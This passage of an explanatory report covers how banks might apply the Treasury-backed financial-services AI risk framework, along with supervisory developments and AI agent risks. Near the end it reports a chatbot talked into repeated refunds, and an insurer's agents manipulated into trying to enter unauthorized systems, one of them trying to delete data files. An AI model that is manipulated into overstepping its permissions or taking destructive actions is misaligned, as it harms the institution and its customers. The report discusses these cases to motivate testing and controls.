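Next comes the comparison. If each objective takes two hours and the group can spare 30 hours a week, comparing all 193 would take about 13 weeks, during which nobody would fix anything. The group would do better to start with the objectives that matter most for its own tools. FTI Consulting gives a useful selection for a bank with a public chatbot and a general-purpose assistant for employees:

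| Tool | Objective | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | GV-6.1.1 | Evaluating and choosing suppliers |
| Chatbot | GV-6.2.3 | Service-level agreements with AI suppliers |
| Chatbot | MS-2.4.1 | Monitoring performance in production |
| Chatbot | MG-4.1.6 | Responding to incidents |
| Employees' assistant | GV-1.2.3 | Acceptable use |
| Employees' assistant | GV-1.1.6 | Handling and keeping data |
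| Employees' assistant | GV-6.1.5 | Documenting the risks of suppliers' AI |
| Employees' assistant | GV-3.2.1 | People's supervision of AI |

The comparison shows which controls are missing but not how much each gap matters. KPMG notes that the Framework is not a risk assessment, so the group needs to do its own to write the roadmap. Suppose the group finds that the chatbot could show a customer someone else's balance and that the bank has no rule on how long to keep AI-drafted meeting agendas. Each counts as one gap, but the bank should close the first before launch and could leave the second until next year.

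### Two objectives worked through

The group now works through two objectives from the Framework, GV-1.1.1 on laws and contracts and MS-2.4.1 on monitoring. Everything else in the table is hypothetical and does not come from the Reference Guide.

| | GV-1.1.1 | MS-2.4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective (from the Framework, in brief) | Build the laws and contracts that apply into policies and operations, and verify compliance as they change | Monitor the AI system's performance in production |
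| Control (hypothetical) | The compliance officer lists the legal duties that each AI system affects, and tests whether the bank can still meet them | Every night, a program compares each balance the chatbot quoted with the bank's own records |
| Evidence (hypothetical) | The dated list and a report on 20 test messages | The nightly reports and a record of what staff did about each error |
| Gap (hypothetical) | The chatbot doesn't pass on customers' reports of unauthorized payments | The supplier reports only outages and customer ratings |
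| Fix (hypothetical) | The supplier adds a handover to the disputes team, and the bank repeats the test before launch | The supplier agrees to send a log of the chatbot's answers every night |

The gap under GV-1.1.1 would be easy to miss. Under federal rules on electronic payments, a bank normally has 10 business days to investigate after a customer reports an unauthorized payment, orally or in writing. The bank's phone staff know this and enter each report in the disputes team's queue. But a customer who sees an unfamiliar $400 payment in the chat may type that she never made it. If the chatbot only replies with a phone number, the 10 days may already have started without anyone at the bank knowing about the report.

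The compliance officer types 20 such messages into the test version, and none reaches the queue. After the supplier adds the handover, 17 arrive. The other three use phrases like "that's not mine", which the chatbot doesn't recognize as a dispute. Once the supplier has fixed this, she should test with 20 new messages, because the supplier may have adjusted the chatbot to fit the first 20.

GV-1.1.1 sets no schedule for such checks. A comparable requirement from HITRUST, an organization that certifies companies' information security, calls for a legal assessment before an AI system goes into use and at least once a year after that. The bank could adopt the same timing and add a check whenever the supplier changes the chatbot.

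MS-2.4.1 belongs to NIST's subcategory Measure 2.4, whose text myctrl.tools reproduces. NIST suggests documenting how a system's results in production differ from the same measurements before launch, so the bank needs a pre-launch figure. Suppose that before launch it asked the chatbot for 500 balances on test accounts and got two wrong answers, an error rate of 0.4%.

The group had first planned for an employee to read 50 conversations a month, which is too few. If the error rate rose to 2%, five times the tested rate, there would still be a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that the sample contained no errors. Finding one error would also be weak evidence that the rate had risen, since a sample of 50 has an 18% chance of containing at least one even at the tested rate.

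The nightly program checks every balance. If customers ask for 3,000 balances a month, it should find about 12 errors at the tested rate and 60 at the higher one, a difference that is easy to see. The check works because the bank has the correct balances on record. There is no such record for the drafting assistant's meeting agendas, so people still have to read a sample of those.

### What 193 objectives could cost

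FTI Consulting calls implementation "a heavy lift" but doesn't say how many hours it takes. The following estimate therefore depends on assumptions, which a bank should replace with its own figures:

- An objective that needs a new control takes 10 hours in the first year: two for the comparison, five to design and introduce the control, and three to collect the first evidence. Renewal takes four hours a year.
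- An objective that an existing control already meets takes three hours in the first year, to confirm this and file the evidence, and one hour a year after that.

| Share of objectives that existing controls meet | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,930 hours | 772 hours |
| A third (64 objectives) | 1,482 hours | 580 hours |
| Half (96 objectives) | 1,258 hours | 484 hours |

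Without any existing controls, the work would take one employee almost a year. If existing controls met half the objectives, it would take about seven and a half months. That saves only 35% of the time because somebody still has to check that the existing controls apply. At 30 hours a week, the group would need about 49 weeks even if a third of the objectives were already met.

The total is only about 1.6% of the 60 employees' working time. But most of the work would fall on the compliance officer and the IT manager, and 1,930 hours is almost half of their combined working year.

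The time per objective affects the result more than the share already met. At 20 hours for each new control, the first row would total 3,860 hours, or nearly two full-time employees. The estimate leaves out software, legal advice and the tests a bank must repeat for every additional AI system.

FTI Consulting thinks a bank probably already has some version of the chatbot controls through its supplier checks and model risk management. A bank that uses the CRI Profile has a further advantage, because it may already have reusable evidence for many of the Profile's diagnostic statements about cybersecurity. The Profile contains 318 of these statements, according to the software company ServiceNow.

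Old controls often cover only part of a new objective, though. Bitsight's *Mapping Security Controls to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* explains that existing security controls partly satisfy NIST's AI outcomes, but that there is no universally accepted table for matching the two. Without one, organizations either duplicate work or leave gaps. For example, the community bank already monitors its servers around the clock and might tick off MS-2.4.1 on that basis. But a server can run normally while the chatbot on it quotes wrong balances. The bank should count an objective as met only after someone has reviewed evidence about the AI system itself.

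### Controls that exist only on paper

A bank could spend all these hours on documents and be no safer. *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One* (Loring and Baptista, 2026) distinguishes between the control that a policy states, the mechanism that carries it out, and the evidence that the mechanism worked. For example, an organization might require a committee to approve every risky AI system, but the committee might hear of new systems only after they are in use.

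The two lawyers suggest testing a control by asking about eight elements. The community bank could do this with the policy it wrote first, "staff will review the chatbot's answers", and with the nightly comparison that replaced it:

| Element | Question | "Staff will review the chatbot's answers" | Nightly comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts the control? | Nobody set a date | The program starts at 1 a.m. |
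| Actor | Who carries it out? | "Staff" | The program, with the IT manager responsible |
| Information | What does the reviewer see? | The conversation, without the true balance | The quoted balance and the true one |
| Authority | Can the reviewer act on a problem? | Unclear | The IT manager may switch off the chatbot |
| Timing | When does it happen? | Perhaps weeks after the answer | Within a day of the answer |
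| Evidence | What record does it leave? | None | A dated report |
| Response | What follows from an error? | Unclear | The IT manager switches off the chatbot after more than three errors in a night, or after a single privacy breach |
| Feedback | Does the bank learn from it? | No | Each error becomes a new test question |

The nightly comparison finds a wrong balance only after the customer has seen it, so the bank also needs its tests before launch. Loring and Baptista stress that advance approval, later monitoring and correction reduce different risks, even if an organization calls all of them "human review".

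The Reference Guide could make the paperwork problem worse if a bank treats it as a list of documents to collect. Four documents for each of 193 objectives would make 772 files, and a project manager might report progress as they accumulate. Lowenstein Sandler predicts that examiners will look past the files and ask who owns a control, which system enforces it and what shows that it works. The firm considers an answer weaker if it comes from a policy binder than from a system log. But a log can also mislead if it records approvals that an employee clicked without reading.

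The best protection is to have the control produce its own evidence, as the nightly program does. SmartSuite advises creating evidence during the work instead of reconstructing it when an auditor asks. An independent audit also helps. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* call for one at least once a year, and for a process that tracks each finding until someone has fixed it. A bank of 60 people may find a yearly audit expensive, but it could ask an auditor to trace five important controls from the policy to the log.

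### Suppliers that won't provide proof

The community bank depends on its supplier for much of its evidence. Suppose the supplier promises that it never trains AI models on customers' conversations but refuses to provide proof, citing trade secrets.

The consultancy RockCyber treats an undocumented vendor claim as an unanswered question. It recommends labeling each important claim as verified, partly verified or "vendor assertion only", and recording which risks the vendor controls, which the customer controls and which fall in between. This doesn't supply the missing proof, but it prevents the bank from filing sales material as evidence and overlooking what is still unverified.

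The bank can replace some of the missing evidence with its own tests, such as checking whether the chatbot quotes the right balance. But these tests can't verify the promise about training, because the chatbot would give the same answers whether or not the supplier copied the conversations.

A better contract would help somewhat. Loring and Baptista point out that such a promise depends on what counts as customer data, whether it also rules out "product improvement", whether it binds subcontractors, and what records the customer may inspect. A supplier could keep a narrow promise and still use the chatbot's answers to improve its next product.

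The most reliable solution is to send the supplier less data. For example, the bank's own software could remove names and account numbers before a question leaves the bank, and insert the balance into the reply afterwards. The supplier could still misuse the conversations, but it would learn much less about any customer. If the product doesn't allow this, the bank has to find another supplier or have an executive accept the remaining risk in writing.

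### AI that the bank doesn't know about

None of these controls applies to a system that is missing from the inventory. FTI Consulting counts six control objectives under Govern 1.6, NIST's subcategory on inventories, ranging from unapproved technology to the combined risks of all AI systems. They deserve priority because a bank could otherwise meet every objective for its three known systems and never notice a fourth, and its report to the board would not reveal the omission.

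Waldman advises recording each system's purpose, data sources, responsible staff and risk rating, among other things. That is a good goal, but a small bank shouldn't wait until it has all of this information to start its list. A list of systems and their owners that it compiles in a week from invoices, supplier replies and conversations with staff will show most of what it has missed.

Employees' private use of AI is harder to find. Randall (2026) reports in *AI governance gaps leave RIAs exposed to a new wave of cyber threats* that unapproved tools, weak oversight and a lack of formal policies leave US investment advisers more exposed to cyberattacks than they realize. These firms are part of the Framework's intended audience, so the basic problem remained eight months after its release.

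The Cloud Security Alliance wants auditors to check how an organization monitors its employees' use of AI tools, for example through usage logs. Such logs would show that a loan officer had opened a public chatbot on an office computer, but not that she had photographed an application with her phone and uploaded the photo at home.

The community bank has also given its employees a reason to do this, since 48 of the 60 have no approved assistant. If a license costs $30 a month, covering them all would cost $17,280 a year. Licenses and clear rules on customer data would probably prevent more leaks than a stricter ban, because employees would no longer have to choose between following the policy and doing their work more easily. The bank could also survey employees anonymously about which tools they use, and promise not to punish anyone for the answers.

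### Do control lists reduce AI failures?

KPMG, FTI Consulting and Lowenstein Sandler all advise institutions on using the Framework, but none of them cites a study showing that institutions with such a framework have fewer AI failures. Evidence of this kind is also scarce outside finance. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) write that few of the many resources for evaluating AI "present evidence of usability or effectiveness in practice". They propose their own assurance framework and have begun to test a prototype.

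The framework will probably bring some benefit. GV-1.1.1 prompted someone at the community bank to check whether daily operations comply with the law, and without that check the bank might never have typed a payment dispute into its chatbot. A bank that only wrote policies would not get this protection.

Comparing the incidents that banks report wouldn't settle the matter, because careful banks are more likely to adopt the Framework. Better monitoring also finds more errors. The community bank would usually have found no errors under its original plan to read 50 conversations a month, whereas the nightly program finds about 12 in the same chatbot. In a simple comparison, the bank would seem to have got worse after adopting the Framework.

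A fairer study would count errors in the same way at every bank. For example, the CRI could recruit 40 small banks that want help with the Framework, then help 20 chosen at random this year and the others next year. Testers with accounts at all 40 could ask every chatbot the same 200 questions at the start and after 12 months. If the first 20 banks improved no more than the others, the Framework would probably have done little for their chatbots, however many objectives they had met.

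## What weight the Framework carries with bank supervisors

A bank would have good reason to use the Framework if its examiners expected to see it, even without proof that the Framework works. No law makes examiners expect it. But within a week of the release, lawyers were telling banks not to assume it would stay optional, and supervisors have since published several documents that bear on whether that advice was right.

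### Why Treasury's release creates no duty

A federal agency generally needs authority from Congress to bind banks, and normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments. Treasury didn't propose a rule. It announced the Framework in a press release, and an industry coalition published it. The Treasury officials behind the project also don't examine banks. The OCC, a Treasury bureau, does examine them, but Congress has barred the Treasury secretary from intervening in the OCC's enforcement cases.

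Even a supervisor's own guidance has limited force. Under rules that the federal bank supervisors adopted in 2021, guidance is not law, and examiners may not criticize a bank just for departing from it. The Framework has less legal weight still:

| Kind of text | Example | What can happen to a bank that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lawsuits, penalties and orders to change its practices |
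| Regulation | The rule on reporting serious computer incidents within 36 hours | Enforcement by its supervisor |
| Supervisory guidance | The model risk guidance of April 2026 | Nothing for that alone, but its supervisor can act if poor risk management leads to a violation or an unsafe practice |
| Aid for examiners | The OCC's framework of November 2026 | Nothing directly, though examiners may use the text to choose their questions |
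| Voluntary industry framework | The FS AI RMF | Nothing directly |

### The laws that bind a bank anyway

A bank that uses AI still has to follow every law that applied to the same work when people did it. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the lack of specific guidance doesn't remove banks' obligation to face the risks. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC likewise holds that AI leaves a bank's legal obligations unchanged but can make it harder to see how a requirement applies or to notice a violation.

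Fair lending law has the clearest consequences. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give specific reasons or explain how to get them. A lender must do this even if its model is complicated and hard to explain.

The law is less settled on disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the housing department and the Federal Trade Commission have all moved away from this theory, according to Ncontracts' *September 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026), while Illinois has written it into state law. The lender in the earlier example, whose model approved 60% of one group and 42% of another, may now face more legal risk under Illinois law than under federal law. The state risk alone would justify keeping its bias tests under Measure 2.11, and a later administration could also return to the old federal position.

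*Consumer protection* law bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, and a practice can be deceptive even if nobody meant to mislead. If a bank knows that the fee chatbot gives 1,200 wrong answers a year and leaves it running, the bank will struggle to defend itself with a completed matrix.

*Safety and soundness* is the broadest duty. Supervisors can act against an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Courts have traditionally described this as one that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and exposes the bank to abnormal risk. If most banks came to follow the Framework, a supervisor could argue under that definition that it shows what prudent banks do.

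The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) have made that argument harder to use. Ncontracts reports that the two agencies narrowed their supervisory standards with a new rule on unsafe or unsound practices. Their October 2025 proposal focused the term on practices likely to materially harm a bank's financial condition. Wrong fees that cost customers $3,000 a month would do far less harm than that at most banks, though they could still break consumer protection law.

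An examiner who finds that the account chatbot has shown one customer another's balance doesn't need the Framework to fault the bank, because federal standards already require banks to protect customer information. Records kept under Measure 2.10.1 might persuade the examiner that the bank had taken reasonable care, but they would not be a defense by themselves.

### How a voluntary standard could harden

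Five days after the release, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler predicted that the Framework "will not remain theoretical guidance" and would become "examination scaffolding", as the FFIEC's standards have for information technology. IT examiners already work through spreadsheets of controls and follow up on fixes.

The comparison has a weakness, because the FFIEC's members are supervisors, who wrote its handbooks for their own examiners. The CRI's earlier cybersecurity framework, the CRI Profile, is a closer precedent. In August 2024 the FFIEC announced that it would retire its own cybersecurity self-assessment tool, and it mentioned the Profile among the resources banks could consider instead, without endorsing any of them. So a CRI document has gained official recognition before without becoming mandatory.

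Internal audits, like examinations, can make the Framework a requirement in practice, because auditors also need something to measure a bank against. Suppose the community bank's auditor reports to the board that 34 of the bank's 193 objectives remain unmet. An examiner can read that report, and a customer's lawyer may be able to obtain it in a lawsuit. The directors would then have to explain why they left 34 known gaps open. A bank that had never used the Framework would have no such report, even though its gaps might well be worse.

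A contract can immediately turn a Framework objective into a duty. If a bank's contract requires its chatbot supplier to meet Manage 3.1.5, the supplier must meet that objective as the contract defines it. A supplier with 200 bank customers might then adopt the Framework for all of them because that's cheaper than negotiating 200 sets of terms.

In a negligence lawsuit, the court would ask what a reasonably careful bank would have done, and the Framework could be evidence of that. The classic American case on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges, and the owners pointed out that most tugs had no radios. The court held them liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a bank that met every objective could still lose if it lacked an obvious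 safeguard that the matrix omits.

Legislators can also reward companies for using a voluntary standard. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defense in some data breach lawsuits if they follow a recognized cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's. A state could offer a similar defense for AI. The Framework uses NIST's categories, so using it could help a bank show that it had followed the NIST AI RMF. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 contained such a defense, but the state replaced the act in 2026, so a bank would need to check the current law before relying on one.

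### The model risk guidance of April 2026

The first test of the Framework's weight with bank supervisors came on 17 April 2026, eight weeks after Treasury released it, when the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly replaced their guidance on model risk. This guidance covers how banks build, check and monitor their quantitative models. The Federal Reserve calls the new text SR 26-2 and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

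The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the guidance of April 2011, and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the model risk booklet in the agency's examiners' handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

The supervisors expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a small minority of the more than 4,000 banks in the United States. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking.

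The guidance also covers fewer systems than before. The 2011 version defined a model as any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce estimates. The new definition requires a "complex" method and drops mathematical theories from the list. It excludes simple arithmetic and ordinary rule-based software. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* also excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them through its own risk management.

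A $50 billion bank with a credit-scoring model, a fraud model and a customer chatbot would therefore apply the guidance to the two models but not to the chatbot. The guidance normally covers neither chatbots nor banks as small as the community bank, but the Framework has 193 objectives for it to consider.

Supervisors also softened the consequences of departing from the guidance. They will not criticize a bank for doing so, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

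None of this suggests that supervisors were about to enforce 230 control objectives. But the exclusion of generative AI also gave banks a reason to use the Framework, because a bank told to use its own judgment has to base that judgment on something. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether banks have an auditable inventory of every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and employees' personal accounts. The Framework's objectives under Govern 1.6 cover this subject.

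SR 11-7 was one of the sources for the Framework's matrix, so some of the objectives probably reflect guidance that supervisors withdrew two months after the Framework came out. The controls may still be sensible, since the new guidance keeps most of the old ideas, but a bank can't justify them to its board as requirements of SR 11-7.

This matters most for small banks, which may accept a consultant's word about what supervisors want. In a 2025 bulletin, the OCC clarified that its model risk guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. If a consultant recommends annual validation because of the Framework's links to SR 11-7, the bank should ask whether its models change enough to make the work worthwhile.

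The three agencies planned to follow the guidance "in the near future" with a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. A request for information collects views and creates no obligations.

### Examiners start asking about AI

Supervisors began asking banks about AI before there was a finished text. By June, they were doing so during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, had asked, among other things, whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

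A bank that followed the Framework could answer some of these questions from its files. Its inventory should show who supplies each system, and its records on human supervision would help answer the question about control. The question about Chinese technology seems to reflect national security concerns more than anything in the Framework's objectives. Examiners apparently based their questions on the news and their own worries rather than on a matrix.

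On 16 September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) released its own resource to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms, according to Targeted News Service. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that it contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. States supervise about 79% of US banks by number, although the very largest banks mostly have national charters. The resource also covers generative AI, and PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) contrasts it with the federal model risk guidance on this point.

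New York relied on risk assessments that banks and insurers already have to make. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that one of the state's top regulators urged firms to keep up with cyber threats and said the launch of powerful new AI models can require an updated assessment. The state's cybersecurity regulation is binding, so a bank there could have to update its assessment because a technology company released a new model, even if the bank had bought nothing.

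### The OCC's framework for examiners

In May, the law firm Goodwin took an OCC report on banking risks as a sign of AI guidance to come (*OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026). On 4 November the OCC did issue a framework on banks' use of AI (or "super intelligence", as federal agencies now call it), Bulletin 2026-54, but addressed it to examiners, not banks.

The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the Framework, which sets no new expectations, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an AI system approves bad loans, for example, they would treat the losses as credit risk, as they would if a loan officer had approved the loans.

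The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars, and two of the components appear under two pillars each. The table applies the pillars to the community bank's account chatbot. The last column gives rough matches with Treasury's Framework, but the OCC did not make these matches.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask about the chatbot | Closest part of Treasury's Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
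| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Can it only look up balances, or also move money? | The Map function |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | What happens if it shows the wrong person's balance? | The Map function |
| Control | Human review, model risk, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Does a payment dispute typed into the chat reach the right team? | GV-1.1.1, MS-2.10.1 |
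| Oversight | Governance, human review, performance monitoring, reporting | Who reads the nightly error report? | GV-3.2.1, MS-2.4.1 |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Who can switch it off on a Saturday night? | MG-4.1.6 |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation, suppliers, internal audit | Where are the test reports, and who checked them? | GV-6.1.1, MG-3.1.5 |

The two frameworks overlap a good deal, so a bank that has done the work for one will have many of the answers for the other. The overlap doesn't mean that the OCC took its text from Treasury's project. In its executive summary and its account of the pillars, the OCC refers to its own model risk bulletin, the statutory definition of AI and the executive order on terminology, but not to Treasury's Framework. Both the OCC and the CSBS belong to the FBIIC, the committee of regulators that made up half of the AIEOG.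 They were therefore among the supervisors most likely to build their examinations around the Framework, but each produced its own text within nine months.

The prediction that the Framework would become the structure for examinations has therefore not come true so far. The reasoning seems sound, but it may apply better to the OCC's document. Morrison Foerster observes that the document sets no expectations but gives banks insight into what examiners may consider. A national bank that knows the sixteen subjects its examiner has read about will probably prepare for all of them, even if the OCC does not intend that.

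The OCC's approach to AI risk appetite shows how this could happen. The OCC doesn't require a bank to have a separate risk appetite statement setting out how much AI risk it will accept. But under governance, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, the board and senior management "may establish" one. A cautious compliance officer could easily read "may" as "should", and after a few examinations most national banks might have such a statement.

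### One stage for the bank or one tier for each use

The two frameworks differ most in what they classify:

| | Treasury's Framework | OCC's examiner framework |
|---|---|---|
| What it classifies | The whole institution, in one of four stages | Each use of AI, in risk tiers |
| Main criteria | How much the institution uses AI, and for what | Possible consequences, transfer of agency and human oversight |
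| Who uses it | Financial institutions and their suppliers | OCC examiners |
| Institutions covered | Banks, insurers, investment firms and others | National banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks |
| What the result affects | How many of the 230 objectives to consider | How closely an examiner looks at a use, and how strong its controls might need to be |

"Transfer of agency" means how far the bank has handed a decision or action over to the system. The OCC distinguishes a human *in the loop*, who approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human *on the loop*, who watches the system at work and has the authority and practical ability to step in. A bank may also consider whether it can reverse a mistake, how sensitive the data is, what permissions the system has and which other systems depend on it.

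Suppose the community bank lets its chatbot refund fees of up to $35 without an employee's approval. The possible loss per customer is small, and the bank can correct a mistaken refund. But because the chatbot now makes this decision itself, it might deserve closer attention under the OCC's criteria. The drafting assistant would need the same attention as before.

Under Treasury's questionnaire, the same $35 refund feature could move the whole bank from Evolving to Embedded, because the chatbot now makes autonomous decisions with sensitive data. The bank would then have 37 more objectives to consider. The OCC's method handles this case better, but it is less useful to a bank that is still deciding what to do, because it sets out considerations for examiners rather than a list of tasks with examples of evidence. A national bank could rank its systems by the OCC's criteria and use Treasury's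 Reference Guide to find controls for the highest-ranked ones.

The OCC also tells examiners to consider a bank's size and complexity. This leaves much to each examiner's judgment, so two similar banks could face quite different examinations. The agency intends to update the framework regularly, so it may reduce these differences as it gains experience.

### Lighter supervision or binding rules

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a meeting of financial regulators in May that AI tools were evolving rapidly and much earlier than many people had thought (Bowman, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*). In July she argued that supervisors should ask less of banks when the use of AI is low-risk. The drafting assistant is a good example of a use that could then need less paperwork. If a bank needs three months of paperwork before 12 employees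 may use AI to write meeting agendas, it will probably lose more in time than it gains in safety.

It matters a lot who decides that a use is low-risk and how often they review that decision. A tool that drafts agendas in March may be summarizing loan applications by June because an employee found that it could. Lighter supervision of low-risk uses is reasonable if the bank can notice such a change, and for that it still needs an inventory and some monitoring.

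Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have many of the tools they need to make sure AI systems operate safely. He acknowledges that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules. The OCC seems to agree with him in part, since it considers some model risk principles instructive for generative AI and agents, even though the April guidance doesn't cover those systems.

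Those principles need some adaptation, however. A traditional credit model gives the same score for the same data until the bank changes the model. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, and its supplier may replace the underlying model overnight, so a validation report could be out of date within a month. Harker's position is stronger on general supervisory practices, such as independent checks and clear responsibility, than on the timing and methods of particular tests.

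State attorneys general want to go further, and Pape (2026) reports their warning in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Federal agencies had spent the year leaving AI agents out of their guidance, and the attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite. This is the closest any of these US officials has come to calling for binding rules on banks' AI. They have a good argument where a failure at one bank would harm people who never chose to deal with it, since neither the bank nor its customers would bear the full cost. But a detailed rule could go out of date before it took effect, which is one reason supervisors have preferred guidance.

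In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked federal supervisors to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She warned that those policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

Her point also bears on how binding the Framework can become. An examiner who finds a gap can raise it in conversation, but a bank under pressure to cut costs may ignore the remark if no formal criticism can follow. Under the current policies, examiners have few ways to make a bank follow the Framework, even if they think highly of it. A future administration could reverse those policies, which would give the Framework's 230 objectives more weight even if the text stayed the same.

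### Signs that anyone uses the Framework

The clearest sign that the Framework is being used comes from Wolters Kluwer (2026), a supplier of compliance software and services, which drew on it for its Trusted AI Value Index, along with the OCC's model risk bulletin and the NIST AI RMF. The index rates eleven bank functions from 1 to 5 on eight layers of control and combines the ratings into one score for each business line. Since at least one commercial product now draws on the Framework, banks may come to apply parts of it without reading the matrix.

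Such a score can hide a serious gap. If it were a simple average, a function with seven ratings of 5 and one rating of 1, for human supervision, would still score 4.5. The index also draws partly on guidance that excludes generative AI, so a bank should ask whether its score applies to a chatbot.

The way people describe the Framework may also be giving it more weight. In September, Kuehner-Hebert introduced the two documents to community bankers by writing that regulators were giving banks "a leg up". stayblog's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Roundup* says the FDIC backs the Framework along with Treasury. Regulators took part in the AIEOG, but their participation did not make the Framework an examination standard. A manager at a small bank could easily miss this distinction and assume examiners will enforce the 230 objectives.

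This evidence comes from a supplier and from people who write about banking. None of it shows that a bank has adopted the Framework, that an examiner has asked for a completed matrix or that a court has relied on one. The advice from KPMG and the law firms shows only that they expect demand.

Examiners' use of the Framework would be hard to see from outside, because federal rules generally forbid banks to disclose what their examiners ask and find. Supplier contracts are mostly private too. The CRI could help by publishing how many institutions have completed the questionnaire, at which stages, and how many went on to collect evidence. A count of downloads would be much less informative, since a bank can download a 400-page guide without reading it.

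## AI agents, shared suppliers and faster attacks

Even if every bank adopted the Framework, it might not protect them from three risks that grew during 2026: AI agents that act without approval, dependence on the same few AI suppliers, and attackers who can exploit software flaws sooner. The CRI itself raised all three in comments to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities that was preparing its own guidance on AI.

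The FSB published its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 10 June and the final version on 15 October. It recommends 12 voluntary practices, on subjects ranging from board oversight to suppliers. The CRI was commenting on the FSB's draft, but most of its points also apply to the CRI's own Framework.

### Does the matrix cover systems that act?

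The matrix seems to cover AI agents mainly through objectives for AI in general. A bank whose AI makes autonomous decisions with sensitive data is at the Embedded stage, so it has all 230 objectives to consider. These include GV-3.2.1 on human supervision of AI, MS-2.4.1 on monitoring and MG-4.1.6 on incidents. Taft's summary in Illinois Lawyer Now and FTI Consulting's selection include no objectives specific to agents. But neither was about agents, so there may be some among the other objectives.

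General objectives can miss what makes an agent risky. Suppose the community bank's chatbot can refund fees of up to $35, as in the earlier example, and a customer talks it into ten $35 refunds in one evening. The bank would lose $350, although no single refund exceeded the limit and the nightly check of quoted balances would find nothing wrong. The bank also needs a limit on total refunds per customer.

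Small error rates also matter more for agents. The FSB notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps toward a goal and make a mistake in any of them. If an agent gets one step in 1,000 wrong and a task takes 200 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%, assuming that mistakes are independent. A test of single steps would show 99.9% accuracy, which understates the risk of an error in the full task.

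An agent can also be dangerous while doing unimportant work. The FSB therefore treats a system's importance to the institution separately from its risk. For example, a bank could operate without an agent that sorts incoming mail, but that agent could cause a serious data breach if it can open every customer's file.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) suggested more specific objectives in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to the draft. Each agent would have its own identity and no more access than its task requires. It could use only approved tools, with limits on amounts where appropriate, and staff would test whether they can stop it. The bank would also monitor the sequence of an agent's actions, which should reveal the ten refunds. AIUC has a commercial interest in such controls because it has its own standard,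 AIUC-1, but banks have long taken similar precautions with employees who handle money.

The FSB found that some banks with AI agents have already added details to their AI inventories, such as which tools each agent can use. In more mature organizations, staff review an agent and "certify" it for use within set boundaries. A bank that uses the Framework could add the same agent details to the inventory it keeps under Govern 1.6.

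### Continuous monitoring

The Cyber Risk Institute told the FSB that generative AI requires a shift from testing fixed software to monitoring risk and performance continuously, because its outputs can vary even under identical conditions. It recommends checking outputs for consistency, monitoring what people enter, and having experts review samples.

The Framework already covers this point fairly well, since MS-2.4.1 is about monitoring in production. But a bank still needs to test an agent before launch. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB's final report describes a large life insurer whose tests showed that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorized systems. One agent tried to delete data files. If the insurer had relied on monitoring alone, it might have discovered this only after losing the files.

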